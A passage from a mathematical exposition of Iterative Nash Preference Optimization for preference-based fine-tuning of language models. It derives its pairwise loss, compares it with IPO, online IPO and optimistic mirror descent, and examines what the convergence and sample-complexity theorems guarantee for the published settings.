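&= \mathbb{E}\big[(2P(y\succ y')-1)\,(s(y)-s(y'))\big] &&\text{(antisymmetry)}\\
&= 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2P(y\succ y')-1)\,s(y)\big] &&\text{(same distribution)}\\
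&= 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2p_t(y)-1)\,s(y)\big] &&\text{(independence)}.
\end{aligned}$$

In the third line, the two responses are interchangeable, so we can swap $y$ and $y'$ in the term containing $s(y')$. Since $P(y\succ y')$ and $P(y'\succ y)$ sum to one, that term then equals the term containing $s(y)$. In the last line, holding $y$ fixed and averaging over an independent opponent from $\pi_t$ turns the preference probability into the expected win rate. We don't have to compute this average, because sampling opponents at random gives it in expectation.

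For the loss with win rates,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[(p_t(y)-p_t(y'))(s(y)-s(y'))\big] &= 2\,\mathbb{E}[p_t(y)s(y)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[p_t(y)]\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)] &&\text{(independence)}\\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[(2p_t(y)-1)\,s(y)\big] &&\text{(mean win rate } \tfrac12).
\end{aligned}$$

The mean win rate is one half because $\pi_t$ ties with itself. Both cross terms, including their prefactors, therefore equal $-\frac{2}{\eta}\mathbb{E}[(2p_t(y)-1)s(y)]$, which completes the proof.

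Besides antisymmetry, the proof requires $h_t$ to be a difference of two scores, one per response. A model with a separate, unconstrained margin for each pair would learn $(P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12)/\eta$ instead of an expected win rate.

### Why one target gives different margins

The loss has a single target, but the margins it produces depend on win rates because the oracle can give different verdicts on the same pair. Suppose only two responses exist and the oracle prefers $b$ to $a$ 90% of the time. With $\eta = 1$, the 90% of comparisons that $b$ wins pull the margin of $b$ over $a$ toward $0.5$, and the 10% that $a$ wins pull it toward $-0.5$. The squared loss is smallest at the average of these targets, $0.9(0.5) - 0.1(0.5) = 0.4$. This equals the difference between the two responses' expected win rates against the opponent, whatever mixture of $a$ and $b$ the opponent plays.

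With three responses, the margins can't all match their own averages. The earlier preference cycle is an example, with current probabilities $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ for $a$, $b$ and $c$ and again $\eta = 1$. Each verdict sets a target margin of $0.5$ in favor of the winner.

| Pair | Share of sampled pairs | Wins for the response named first | Average label | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ over $b$ | 30% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.18 |
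| $b$ over $a$ | 20% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| $c$ over $a$ | 12% | 20% | −0.3 | 0.25 |

(The other 38% of pairs contain the same response twice. Their margin is zero for every policy, so they have no effect.)

Since margins are differences of scores, the margin of $c$ over $a$ must be the sum of the other two. The average labels violate this, as $0.4 + 0.4$ is not $-0.3$, so the best fit cannot match all three. The fitted margins exactly match the differences between the win rates of 0.39, 0.46 and 0.64 computed earlier: $0.64 - 0.46 = 0.18$, $0.46 - 0.39 = 0.07$ and $0.64 - 0.39 = 0.25$.

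The new policy thus moves toward $c$ and away from $a$ even though $a$ beats $c$ four times in five. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $s(y)$ to zero explains why:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[s(y)-s(y')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\frac{P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12}{\eta}\right] = \frac{p_t(y)-\tfrac12}{\eta}.$$

At the optimum, a response's average margin over its opponents equals its average label. For example, response $c$ faces $b$ half the time and $a$ one fifth of the time, so its average label is $0.5(0.4) + 0.2(-0.3) = 0.14$, which is its win rate minus one half.

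The training loss does not go to zero, because no policy can predict the verdicts perfectly. In the example, leaving the policy unchanged gives a loss of 0.25, and the exact mirror descent step lowers it only to 0.232. On pairs of $a$ and $c$, the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.46. A training loss close to zero suggests that the model has memorized individual verdicts.

### The algorithm

Putting the steps together gives INPO's basic procedure:

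```
Input: reference policy π_ref, preference oracle P,
       number of rounds T, pairs per round n, constants τ and η

π_1 ← π_ref
for t = 1, ..., T:
    D_t ← empty dataset
    repeat n times:
        draw a prompt x
        draw two responses y, y' to x independently from π_t
        ask the oracle once which of them is better
        add (x, preferred response y_w, rejected response y_l) to D_t
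    π_(t+1) ← the policy π that minimizes the average over D_t of
              ( h_t(π, y_w, y_l) − 1/(2η) )²
return π_(T+1)
```

Both $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_t$ stay fixed during a round, so a developer can compute their log-probabilities for each pair once and store them. Each gradient step then runs only the model being trained.

A model that carries out the step has in effect estimated the win rates, because the minimizer's scores equal the win rates divided by $\eta$, up to a constant. Recovering the average of $\pm 0.5$ labels to within 0.05 takes about 100 verdicts, the same as for a win rate. The only saving is that INPO doesn't need a separate estimate for each response, since the network can pool verdicts on similar responses and prompts. How well it does so is an empirical question that Proposition 6 doesn't address.

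### When the premises fail

If the pairs come from some other policy $\mu$, for instance because a developer reuses last round's data, the proof still holds with $\mu$ in place of $\pi_t$ in the sampling, since $\mu$ also ties with itself. But minimizing the loss then gives a step against $\mu$ instead of $\pi_t$, as Liu and colleagues note for the IPO version of the loss. If, in the example, the pairs came from an old policy with probabilities $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$, the win rates would be 0.70, 0.22 and 0.51, and the fitted margin of $c$ over $a$ would be $-0.19$ instead of $0.25$. Zhang and colleagues call sampling from the current policy "crucial" for this reason.

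The problem is worse if the two responses in a pair come from different policies, such as one from the current model and one from an old dataset. Each response's score is then a blend of its win rates against the two policies, with weights that vary by response, and the result is generally not a mirror descent step against either policy. Choosing the pair after seeing the responses also breaks independence. Zhang and colleagues do this in their experiments, training on the best and worst of eight samples, and the section on the training recipe covers the consequences.

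A judge that favours whichever response it reads first violates the assumption that $P(y\succ y')$ and $P(y'\succ y)$ sum to one. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption explicitly for the same kind of loss. However, two independent draws are equally likely to come in either order, so the loss depends only on the preference averaged over both orders. If the judge ignores the content in 20% of comparisons and picks the response shown first, every fitted margin shrinks by 20%, which has the same effect as a larger $\eta$ with the mixture left unchanged. In the example, the margin of $c$ over $a$ falls from 0.25 to 0.20 and the ranking stays the same. This no longer holds if the order depends on the responses. For example, if a program always shows the shorter response first, the judge's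 bias becomes a preference for short answers. Shuffling the order also does not correct a judge that prefers long answers in either position, because the loss treats that bias as a real preference.

In the uniqueness proof, the minimizer can be any policy with the same possible responses as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but a neural network may be unable to represent the exact step. Since Proposition 6 holds for every policy separately, minimizing the pairwise loss still picks the member of the model class with the lowest $L_t$, whose margins are closest to the correct ones on average over pairs from $\pi_t$. For example, if the model can't change the ratio of $a$ to $b$, it treats them as a single response with their average win rate, 0.44, and gives $c$ a margin of $0.64 - 0.44 = 0.20$ over both. The probability of $c$ then rises to 34.4%, almost the same as in the exact step. But $a$ ends at 18.8%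 instead of the exact step's 17.8%, because the model can't lower the probability of $a$ relative to $b$ to reflect $a$'s lower win rate. The fit can be much poorer for responses that $\pi_t$ rarely produces, because they count for little in the average.

The most serious problem in practice seems to be having too few pairs. A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, and each sampled pair gets one verdict, so there may be no opposing verdict to average it with. A network flexible enough to fit every pair separately will set every margin to $1/(2\eta)$. In the example, a single comparison of $a$ with $c$ has an 80% chance of pulling the margin of $a$ over $c$ toward $+0.5$, even though the correct value is $-0.25$.

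*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO's common target for strengthening the training signal for pairs with a small true margin and weakening it for pairs with a large one. This is fair for a model that fits each pair on its own. With enough comparisons, however, the fitted margins differ as they should, so the criticism is about how well the network generalizes from single verdicts. Zhang and colleagues leave a finite-sample analysis to future work.

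Zhang and colleagues set $\eta = 0.005$, which makes the target margin 100. For two responses of 300 tokens each, starting from $\pi_t = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, a policy could reach this margin by making each token of the preferred response about 18% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 15% less likely. But a token with a probability of 95% can't become 18% more likely, so some of the margin has to come from making the rejected response even less likely.

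The loss also doesn't stop both responses from becoming less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls the ratio of two probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. With comparisons among all responses, the ratios determine every probability, because the probabilities sum to one. But if the dataset contains only pairs of $b$ and $c$, it doesn't constrain the probability of $a$. A policy could put 90% on $a$, split the rest between $b$ and $c$ in the right ratio, and fit the data perfectly.

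Even a policy that fits the target margin perfectly can leave the preferred response less likely than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO makes the preferred response more likely only if the target margin is large enough to overcome the starting model's bias toward the rejected response. In the example, $\pi_t$ makes the preferred response $c$ 0.6 times as likely as $b$. Reaching the full margin of 0.5 multiplies this ratio by $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, which gives 0.99, so $b$ is still slightly more likely. This isn't a defect in itself in an iterative method, because each round is meant to change the policy by a limited amount and the next round can continue from there.

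### From IPO to INPO

Azar and colleagues introduced IPO, short for identity preference optimization, in 2023. As Calandriello and colleagues summarize it, IPO looks for the policy that maximizes

$$P(\pi \succ \mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the fixed policy that generated the data. The name comes from a more general objective that applies some increasing function to the preference probability. IPO uses the identity function, which leaves the probability as it is. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method, for $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, as RLHF with an unusual reward, namely a response's win rate against the reference policy.

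The solution is $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\mu)/\tau}$, and the loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix a weakness of DPO. If the data contain only one preference label for a pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the log-ratio grows, so the loss doesn't stop the policy from becoming nearly deterministic. IPO's squared loss has its minimum at a finite margin and penalizes larger ones. INPO's loss does the same within each round, although the margins can accumulate over several rounds.

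Two settings of INPO recover IPO's loss. If $\tau = \eta$, the current policy drops out of $h_t$ and the loss is exactly IPO's, applied to fresh pairs from $\pi_t$. Its minimizer is the greedy update of the previous section, which is unstable when $\tau$ is small. If $\tau = 0$, the reference policy drops out instead, and each round is IPO with the previous round's policy as its reference. This method is known as *iterated IPO*. Liu and colleagues ran it on the three-response game using only sampled verdicts. With enough samples per round, it circled the equilibrium just as exact mirror descent does, as expected from the equivalence of the two losses.

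For values in between, INPO's first round is also an IPO round, because training starts at $\pi_1 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The averaging argument depends on a squared loss being minimized at the mean, so the squared loss can't simply be replaced with DPO's logistic loss. When the oracle prefers one of two responses 90% of the time, IPO fits $\tau$ times the log-ratio to 0.4, whereas DPO fits it to the log-odds, 2.2. Calandriello and colleagues prove that in a game with two responses, the regularized Nash policy is a stationary point of DPO on fresh samples only if the oracle is indifferent between them.

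Those researchers had also moved IPO from fixed data to self-play a few months before INPO. Their *online IPO* keeps IPO's loss but draws each pair from the policy being trained, so the sampling policy changes with every gradient step. The gradient ignores how the policy affects which pairs are drawn. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the expected gradient is zero exactly at the Nash policy of the regularized game, and that it has the same direction as the gradient in self-play by gradient ascent. They expect the pairwise form to be less noisy than an update based on one response at a time, since each comparison changes the probabilities of both responses.

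Zhang and colleagues reasonably object that it is unclear whether online IPO effectively minimizes its objective. A vanishing gradient at the right policy doesn't imply that training reaches that policy, and the loss itself changes whenever the sampling policy does. INPO freezes the sampling policy $\pi_t$ for a whole round, so each round is an ordinary regression problem with a known solution, but the data become stale as the model moves away from $\pi_t$ during the round.

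The two methods are closer than this contrast suggests. At the start of a round, when $\pi = \pi_t$,

$$h_t(\pi_t, y_w, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\eta} = \frac{\tau}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right).$$

Online IPO squares the bracket on the right. For $\tau > 0$, INPO's first gradient in every round is therefore online IPO's gradient multiplied by $\tau/\eta$. Drawing new pairs and replacing $\pi_t$ after each gradient step would turn INPO into online IPO with a smaller learning rate.

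### INPO as adversarial imitation

More recently, *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) interprets INPO as a form of adversarial imitation learning. Adversarial imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert by alternating between fitting a reward function that scores the expert's outputs above the model's and changing the model so that its outputs score higher. In INPO, the preference oracle takes the expert's place.

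Li and colleagues define the reward of a pair as $r(y,y') = \eta\,h_t(\pi,y,y')$ and choose it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_t}\big[(p_t(y)-p_t(y'))\,r(y,y')\big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_t}\big[r(y,y')^2\big].$$

The reward should be high where the response listed first has the higher win rate, and the quadratic penalty keeps it from growing without limit. Completing the square shows that the best reward is $p_t(y)-p_t(y')$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$. Substituting the definition of $r$ gives INPO's loss $L_t$ up to a factor and a constant. Because the reward is a function of the policy, fitting it also updates the policy. Proposition 6 gives the version of the loss without win rates.

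The algebra is sound, but INPO matches the general framework less closely than Li and colleagues suggest. They say that INPO uses the same penalty as their own method, a mixed average of $r^2$ over preferred and rejected samples. With their weights for INPO, that penalty would weight each pair in proportion to $p_t(y)+p_t(y')$. Their proof uses an unweighted average over pairs, which equals the mixed average only when the win rates in a pair sum to one.

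They also infer that whatever a self-play method imitates limits how far it can improve. Their evidence is a run of their own method on the language model Qwen3-4B, whose average score on four benchmarks stopped improving after the third of six rounds. That method copies a fixed set of reference answers, so a ceiling is unsurprising. INPO has no reference answers, and its labels change each round because they come from comparing the model's latest responses with each other. Any ceiling it has comes from the oracle's judgment and the responses the model can produce.

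## What the convergence theorems guarantee

With enough pairs and a flexible enough model, one round of INPO carries out one step of mirror descent. Zhang and colleagues separately prove three results about whether repeated steps lead to the Nash policy, all for the regularized game: a bound on the regret, a bound on the duality gap of the averaged policy, and a convergence rate for the final policy.

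### What the proofs assume

The convergence theorems apply to the exact update with known win rates, a setting Zhang and colleagues call the planning problem. Proposition 6 extends them to the pairwise loss only if the number of comparisons is unlimited, the model can represent every exact update, and the optimizer finds the minimum of the loss in every round.

The proofs also need a constant $B$ with

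$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right| \le B \quad\text{for every response } y \text{ and every round } t.$$

The gradient contains $\tau$ times this log-ratio, so without a bound a single step could be arbitrarily large. Liu and colleagues object that earlier work assumes the bound, but for exact updates with $0 < \tau \le \eta$ it follows from the update itself. Up to normalization, the log-ratio is a weighted sum of past win rates, with weights that add up to at most $1/\tau$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the log-ratio stays between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$. Therefore $B = 1/\tau$ always works, and the constant $C = \max(B\tau, 1)$ in the theorems equals 1. The bound isn't guaranteed for a trained network, which can miss the exact update by any amount on responses it rarely produces.

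### The averaged policy

The standard analysis of mirror descent gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \;\le\; \eta D + \frac{(1 + 4\tau^2B^2)\,T}{\eta}, \qquad D = \max_\pi \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The term $\eta D$ accounts for starting far from a good policy, and it grows as the steps get smaller. The other term grows with every round because each step reacts to a single opponent and may overshoot, a problem that smaller steps reduce. Zhang and colleagues balance the two terms by setting $\eta = C\sqrt{T/D}$, which gives regret of order $C\sqrt{TD}$ and a duality gap of order $C\sqrt{D/T}$ for the averaged policy. Halving the guaranteed gap therefore takes four times as many rounds, and a developer has to choose $T$ in advance to set $\eta$.

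For the game without a KL penalty, Zhang and colleagues later gave the bound with its constant, $4\sqrt{D/T}$. In the three-response example with reference probabilities $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, $D$ is $\log 5 = 1.61$, the divergence of a policy that always answers $a$. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 2,600 rounds. For text, $D$ is the negative log-probability of the least likely response the reference policy can generate. If that is only 300 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), equivalent to 300 tokens with a probability of 37% each, the same guarantee takes 480,000 rounds.

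INPO also doesn't return the averaged policy. Using that policy would require keeping every past model, as in fictitious play, and Liu and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this with language models.

### The final policy

The theorem that matches INPO's output is about the last policy. Writing $\pi^*_\tau$ for the Nash policy of the regularized game, as before, Zhang and colleagues prove that

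$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; \Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_t) + \frac{8C^2}{\eta^2}.$$

Each round removes a fraction $\tau/\eta$ of the remaining distance and may add an error. They use a general lemma about mirror descent, but there is a more direct way to see why this holds. The update is $\pi_{t+1}(y) = \pi_t(y)\,e^{-g_t(y)/\eta}/Z$, where $g_t$ is the gradient, so the distance changes by exactly

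$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t) = \frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\tau}[g_t] + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[e^{-g_t/\eta}\big].$$

By Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm is at most $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g_t]/\eta$ plus an error of order $1/\eta^2$. What remains is the difference between the average gradients under the two policies. Inserting the formula for $g_t$ gives

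$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\tau}[g_t] = \big[J(\pi^*_\tau,\pi_t) - \tfrac12\big] + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

The bracket is never negative, because the Nash policy has a payoff of at least one half against every opponent. The difference is therefore at least $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t)$, and dividing by $\eta$ gives the contraction.

This step of the proof requires $\tau > 0$ because the contraction comes entirely from the log-ratio $\tau\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in the gradient. With $\tau = 0$, only the bracket is left. In the three-response cycle, the bracket is zero for every $\pi_t$, so nothing offsets the outward drift described earlier.

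With a constant $\eta$, the inequality doesn't imply convergence even for positive $\tau$. The errors keep coming, and the bound levels off at $8C^2/(\eta\tau)$. To get rid of this floor, Zhang and colleagues let $\eta$ grow, so that the steps shrink:

$$\eta_t = \frac{\tau(t+2)}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{32C^2}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

The paper cites this $O(1/T)$ rate as the reason for returning the last policy. However, the published algorithm keeps $\eta$ constant, so the rate applies to a variant of INPO that the paper's experiments did not use.

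### Linear convergence with small steps

Liu and colleagues close this gap for constant $\eta$. They analyse the same update because COMAL uses it to solve a regularized game before moving the reference policy. In INPO's convention, their theorem is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) \le \Big(1-\frac{\tau}{2\eta}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_t) \qquad\text{if}\quad \frac1\eta \le \frac{\tau}{\tau^2+0.5}.$$

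There is no error term, so the distance shrinks geometrically to zero. They also don't need the constant $B$.

The improvement comes from a better account of the error. Zhang and colleagues bound it by the size of the gradient, which stays the same however close the policy gets to equilibrium. At the Nash policy itself, $g_t$ has the same value for every response and the update doesn't move at all, so this is needlessly pessimistic. Liu and colleagues bound the error by how far the policy moves in the round, which does vanish near equilibrium. Win rates are averages over the opponent's responses, so they can't change much if the opponent hardly changes. The proof arrives at

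$$\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{2\eta}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) \le \Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t) - \Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}-\frac{1}{2\eta\tau}\Big)\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t).$$

If the last coefficient is at least zero, the last term only helps and can be dropped. This condition limits the step size and is equivalent to $\eta \ge \tau + 1/(2\tau)$.

A weak penalty therefore slows convergence, because the steps have to be small and each step removes little of the distance. Even with the largest step the theorem allows, reducing the distance by a factor of $e$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ rounds.

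### The published settings

Zhang and colleagues trained for three rounds with $\eta = 0.005$ and $\tau = \eta/3 = 1/600$. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues insert these values into their theorems, so the numbers below are calculated from the published formulas.

Training starts at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the Nash policy is at most $1/(2\tau)$, or 300 nats. To see this, note that $\pi^*_\tau$ has a payoff of one half against itself. Switching one player to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would remove that player's KL penalty and give a payoff of at least $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Because $\pi^*_\tau$ is a best response to itself, this payoff can't exceed one half, which gives the bound.

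The error term $8C^2/\eta^2$ is at least 320,000 nats per round. After one round, the theorem guarantees only that the policy is within about 320,200 nats of a target that was at most 300 nats away at the start. Hoeffding's lemma with $B = 1/\tau$ gives a smaller error of $1/(2\eta^2)$, but this is still 20,000 nats. The schedule with growing $\eta_t$ gives 2.3 million nats after three updates. The regret bound allows a duality gap of more than 400, but exact updates can't produce a policy with a gap above 3.

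Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to INPO at this $\tau$, because it requires a step size $1/\eta$ of at most 0.0033 and INPO's is 200, about 60,000 times the limit.

The table compares this $\tau$ with $\tau = 0.1$, which Liu and colleagues used in their simulations. Meeting the target of 0.02 nats guarantees that the two policies' win rates against any opponent differ by at most ten percentage points.

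| | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 1/600$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible distance at the start | 5 nats | 300 nats |
| Smallest $\eta$ allowed for the linear rate | 5.1 | 300 |
| Rounds to reach 0.02 nats at the linear rate | 560 | 3.5 million |
| Rounds to reach 0.02 nats with growing $\eta_t$ | 160,000 | 576 million |

These are upper bounds, so INPO can converge even when they don't guarantee it. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, the policy converges with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 3.3$, although $\eta$ is below the 5.1 that their condition requires.

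The three-response game is small enough to find the actual limit. Close to the Nash policy, the exact update multiplies a small deviation in the log-probabilities by an average factor per round of

$$\sqrt{\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big)^2 + \frac{\omega^2}{\eta^2}}, \qquad \omega^2 = m^2\,\pi^*_\tau(a)\,\pi^*_\tau(b)\,\pi^*_\tau(c),$$

where $m = 1.1$ is the sum of the winning margins around the cycle. The pull toward the reference policy shrinks the deviation, and the cycle turns it sideways and enlarges it. With Nash probabilities near $4/11$, $3/11$ and $4/11$, $\omega$ is about 0.21. The factor is below 1 only if $\eta > (\tau^2+\omega^2)/(2\tau)$, which for $\tau = 1/600$ means $\eta$ above 13.

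The theorem's requirement of 300 is about 23 times larger than this game needs, but INPO's $\eta$ of 0.005 is 2,600 times too small. At that value, a small deviation from the Nash policy grows about 40-fold in one round, so exact updates can't settle at the Nash policy.

Without a cycle, $m$ is zero. If each preference probability equals one half plus a difference of two scores, the opponent doesn't affect which responses win more often, and exact updates converge for any $\eta \ge \tau$. When $\tau/\eta = 1/3$, three rounds cover $1-(2/3)^3$, or about 70%, of the distance from the reference policy to the Nash policy in log-probabilities. A cycle is also harmless if some other response beats everything in it, because the Nash policy then gives the cycle almost no probability.

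The theorems motivate INPO's update, but they don't cover the published runs. Those runs may well have worked because the judge's preferences were close to a ranking, which is the case where a general preference game matters least.

### Optimistic mirror descent

Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), which drops the reference penalty and works on the original game. It aims to converge faster by predicting the next opponent.

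Plain mirror descent reacts to the opponent it has just met. But in self-play, the next opponent is the model's own next version, which should resemble the current one if the steps are small. ONPO therefore uses the latest win rates as a forecast. It keeps an auxiliary policy $\pi'_t$ alongside the playing policy $\pi_t$, and in INPO's convention for $\eta$ its two updates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi'_{t+1}(y) &\propto \pi'_t(y)\,e^{p_t(y)/\eta} &&\text{(record the round just played)}\\
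\pi_{t+1}(y) &\propto \pi'_{t+1}(y)\,e^{p_t(y)/\eta} &&\text{(assume the next round will be the same)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The auxiliary policy adds up all win rates so far, and the playing policy counts the latest ones a second time as a forecast of the next round's. The auxiliary policy never includes this forecast, so the next round's results simply replace it. In practice, ONPO fits both policies with INPO's pairwise loss at $\tau = 0$ on the same comparisons, so a round requires two training runs but no additional verdicts from the judge.

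The theorem bounds the duality gap of the averaged policy by $4\sqrt{D}/T$, where plain mirror descent has $4\sqrt{D}/\sqrt{T}$. To see where the faster rate comes from, consider the regret bound for optimistic mirror descent, which apart from the first round is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \le \eta D + \frac1\eta\sum_t \max_y |p_t(y)-p_{t-1}(y)|^2 - \frac{\eta}{4}\sum_t \|\pi_t-\pi_{t-1}\|_1^2.$$

The middle term is the regret added by wrong forecasts. Since $p_t$ is measured against $\pi_t$, it can't change by more than the policy does, and for $\eta \ge 2$ the negative term cancels the middle term. The total regret stays below a constant however long the game lasts, so the average regret falls as $1/T$.

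The cancellation fails in the regularized game because the forecast error there also includes the change in the log-probabilities, which can be large even if the probabilities barely move. This gives Zhang and colleagues a technical reason to drop the penalty as well.

The printed constant appears to be too small when $D$ is large. The theorem caps the step size at $1/2$, and the cap applies whenever $D$ exceeds $1/4$. The proof then gives a gap of about $4D/T$ instead of $4\sqrt{D}/T$. With $D = 300$, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 12,000 rounds, which is still a fortieth of what plain mirror descent needs.

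As with INPO, the theorem does not cover the experiments. They use $\eta = 0.01$, which gives a step size of 100, while the theorem allows at most $1/2$. They also train for only three or five rounds and return the last policy, while the theorem applies to the average policy.

There is better news about the last policy from game theory. ONPO's exact update is the same as *optimistic multiplicative weights*, which Liu and colleagues write in one line:

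$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2p_t(y)-p_{t-1}(y)}{\eta}\right).$$

Earlier proofs show that optimistic mirror descent converges in the last iterate in zero-sum games without regularization. In the three-response game with $\tau = 0$ and $\eta = 1$, plain mirror descent near the Nash policy moves away from it by about 2.2% per round on average. The optimistic version moves about 2.3% closer, because its forecast accounts for the turn of the cycle. It also needs small enough steps, which in this game means $\eta$ above 0.36, about 36 times the value in ONPO's experiments.

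### Learning from samples

All of these results assume exact win rates. When comparisons are sampled, the responses that the model never writes are a further obstacle.

Suppose one rare response $z$ always beats all the others, which tie with one another, and the reference policy produces $z$ with probability $e^{-1/(4\tau)}$. A player who always answers $z$ incurs a KL penalty of $\tau \times 1/(4\tau) = 1/4$ and wins almost every time, for a payoff of about $3/4$. The reference policy therefore has a duality gap of about $1/2$, even with the penalty included. At $\tau = 1/600$, it produces $z$ with probability $e^{-150}$, or about one in $10^{65}$.

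Exact mirror descent finds $z$ quickly because it uses the win rate of every response, however rare. At INPO's published settings, the first update would multiply the odds of $z$ by $e^{100}$, and after the second the policy would almost always answer $z$. But a model that learns from its own samples will never sample $z$, so every comparison it trains on is between two ordinary responses and contains no information about $z$.

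Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove a lower bound of this kind for INPO. They construct a game in which, if INPO draws $n$ samples per round for $T$ rounds and

$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\tau)},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the duality gap stays above a constant in every round. The number of samples needed is thus exponential in $1/\tau$. Their setting is favourable to the learner in other respects: the set of policies is finite, it contains the Nash policy, and it contains the exact mirror descent updates except very close to equilibrium.

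In the example above, changing INPO's target margin or replacing its squared loss wouldn't reveal $z$, because the loss would still be an average over pairs from the current policy. The lower bound is for a worst case, and it doesn't establish how often real preferences have this structure. Language models generalize, so training can make a good response more likely before the model has ever generated it, because it shares features with responses that won.

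Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), separates exploration from improvement. Besides the policy being trained, it maintains an *explorer*, an opponent chosen to expose parts of the game that the data cover poorly. Each comparison pair contains one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer. ENPO then fits the next policy to the pairs from all rounds so far. In the notation used here, the loss for a pair is

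$$\left(h_t(\pi,y,y') - \frac{\hat p_t(y)-\hat p_t(y')}{\eta}\right)^2,$$

where $\hat p_t(y)$ is an *estimate* of the response's win rate against the current policy. The training objective also rewards the new policy for giving high probability to fresh samples from the current one. An earlier exploratory version of DPO has a similar term with the opposite sign, which pushes probability away from familiar responses in order to find new ones. ENPO leaves that job to the explorer and uses the term to keep the updates stable.

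This loss is INPO's objective before Proposition 6 removes the win rates. ENPO can't replace them with a constant target margin, because the two responses in a pair come from different policies. It therefore loses the feature that distinguishes INPO from methods such as SPPO, a loss without win rates, but its regret bound is not exponential in $1/\tau$. An older algorithm by Ye and colleagues already had such a bound, but it must fit an explicit preference model and solve a minimax problem over policies, which is impractical for large language models. For fine-tuning, Nan and colleagues use a simplified variant of ENPO that replaces the search for an explorer with a surrogate.

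For INPO as published, there is still no theorem that bounds the duality gap after a given number of comparisons.

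## Regularization toward the reference policy

INPO's update has two KL penalties, but only the one toward $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ affects which policies training can converge to. This penalty moves the equilibrium, so INPO's target policy can lose to some opponents more than half the time.

Researchers disagree about whether to accept regularization toward a fixed reference policy. INPO keeps the reference policy fixed, COMAL replaces it from time to time, and ONPO drops the regularization term.

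### How far the equilibrium moves

The Nash policy of the regularized game satisfies

$$\tau \log\frac{\pi^*_\tau(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = p(y) + \text{const},$$

where $p(y)$ is the win rate of $y$ against $\pi^*_\tau$ itself. Take the three-response cycle with reference policy $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$ and write $(\alpha, \beta, \gamma)$ for the probabilities of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Subtracting the equation for $b$ from the other two gives

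$$\begin{aligned}
\tau\Big[\log\frac{\alpha}{0.2} - \log\frac{\beta}{0.5}\Big] &= 1.1\gamma - 0.4\\
\tau\Big[\log\frac{\gamma}{0.3} - \log\frac{\beta}{0.5}\Big] &= 0.4 - 1.1\alpha.
\end{aligned}$$

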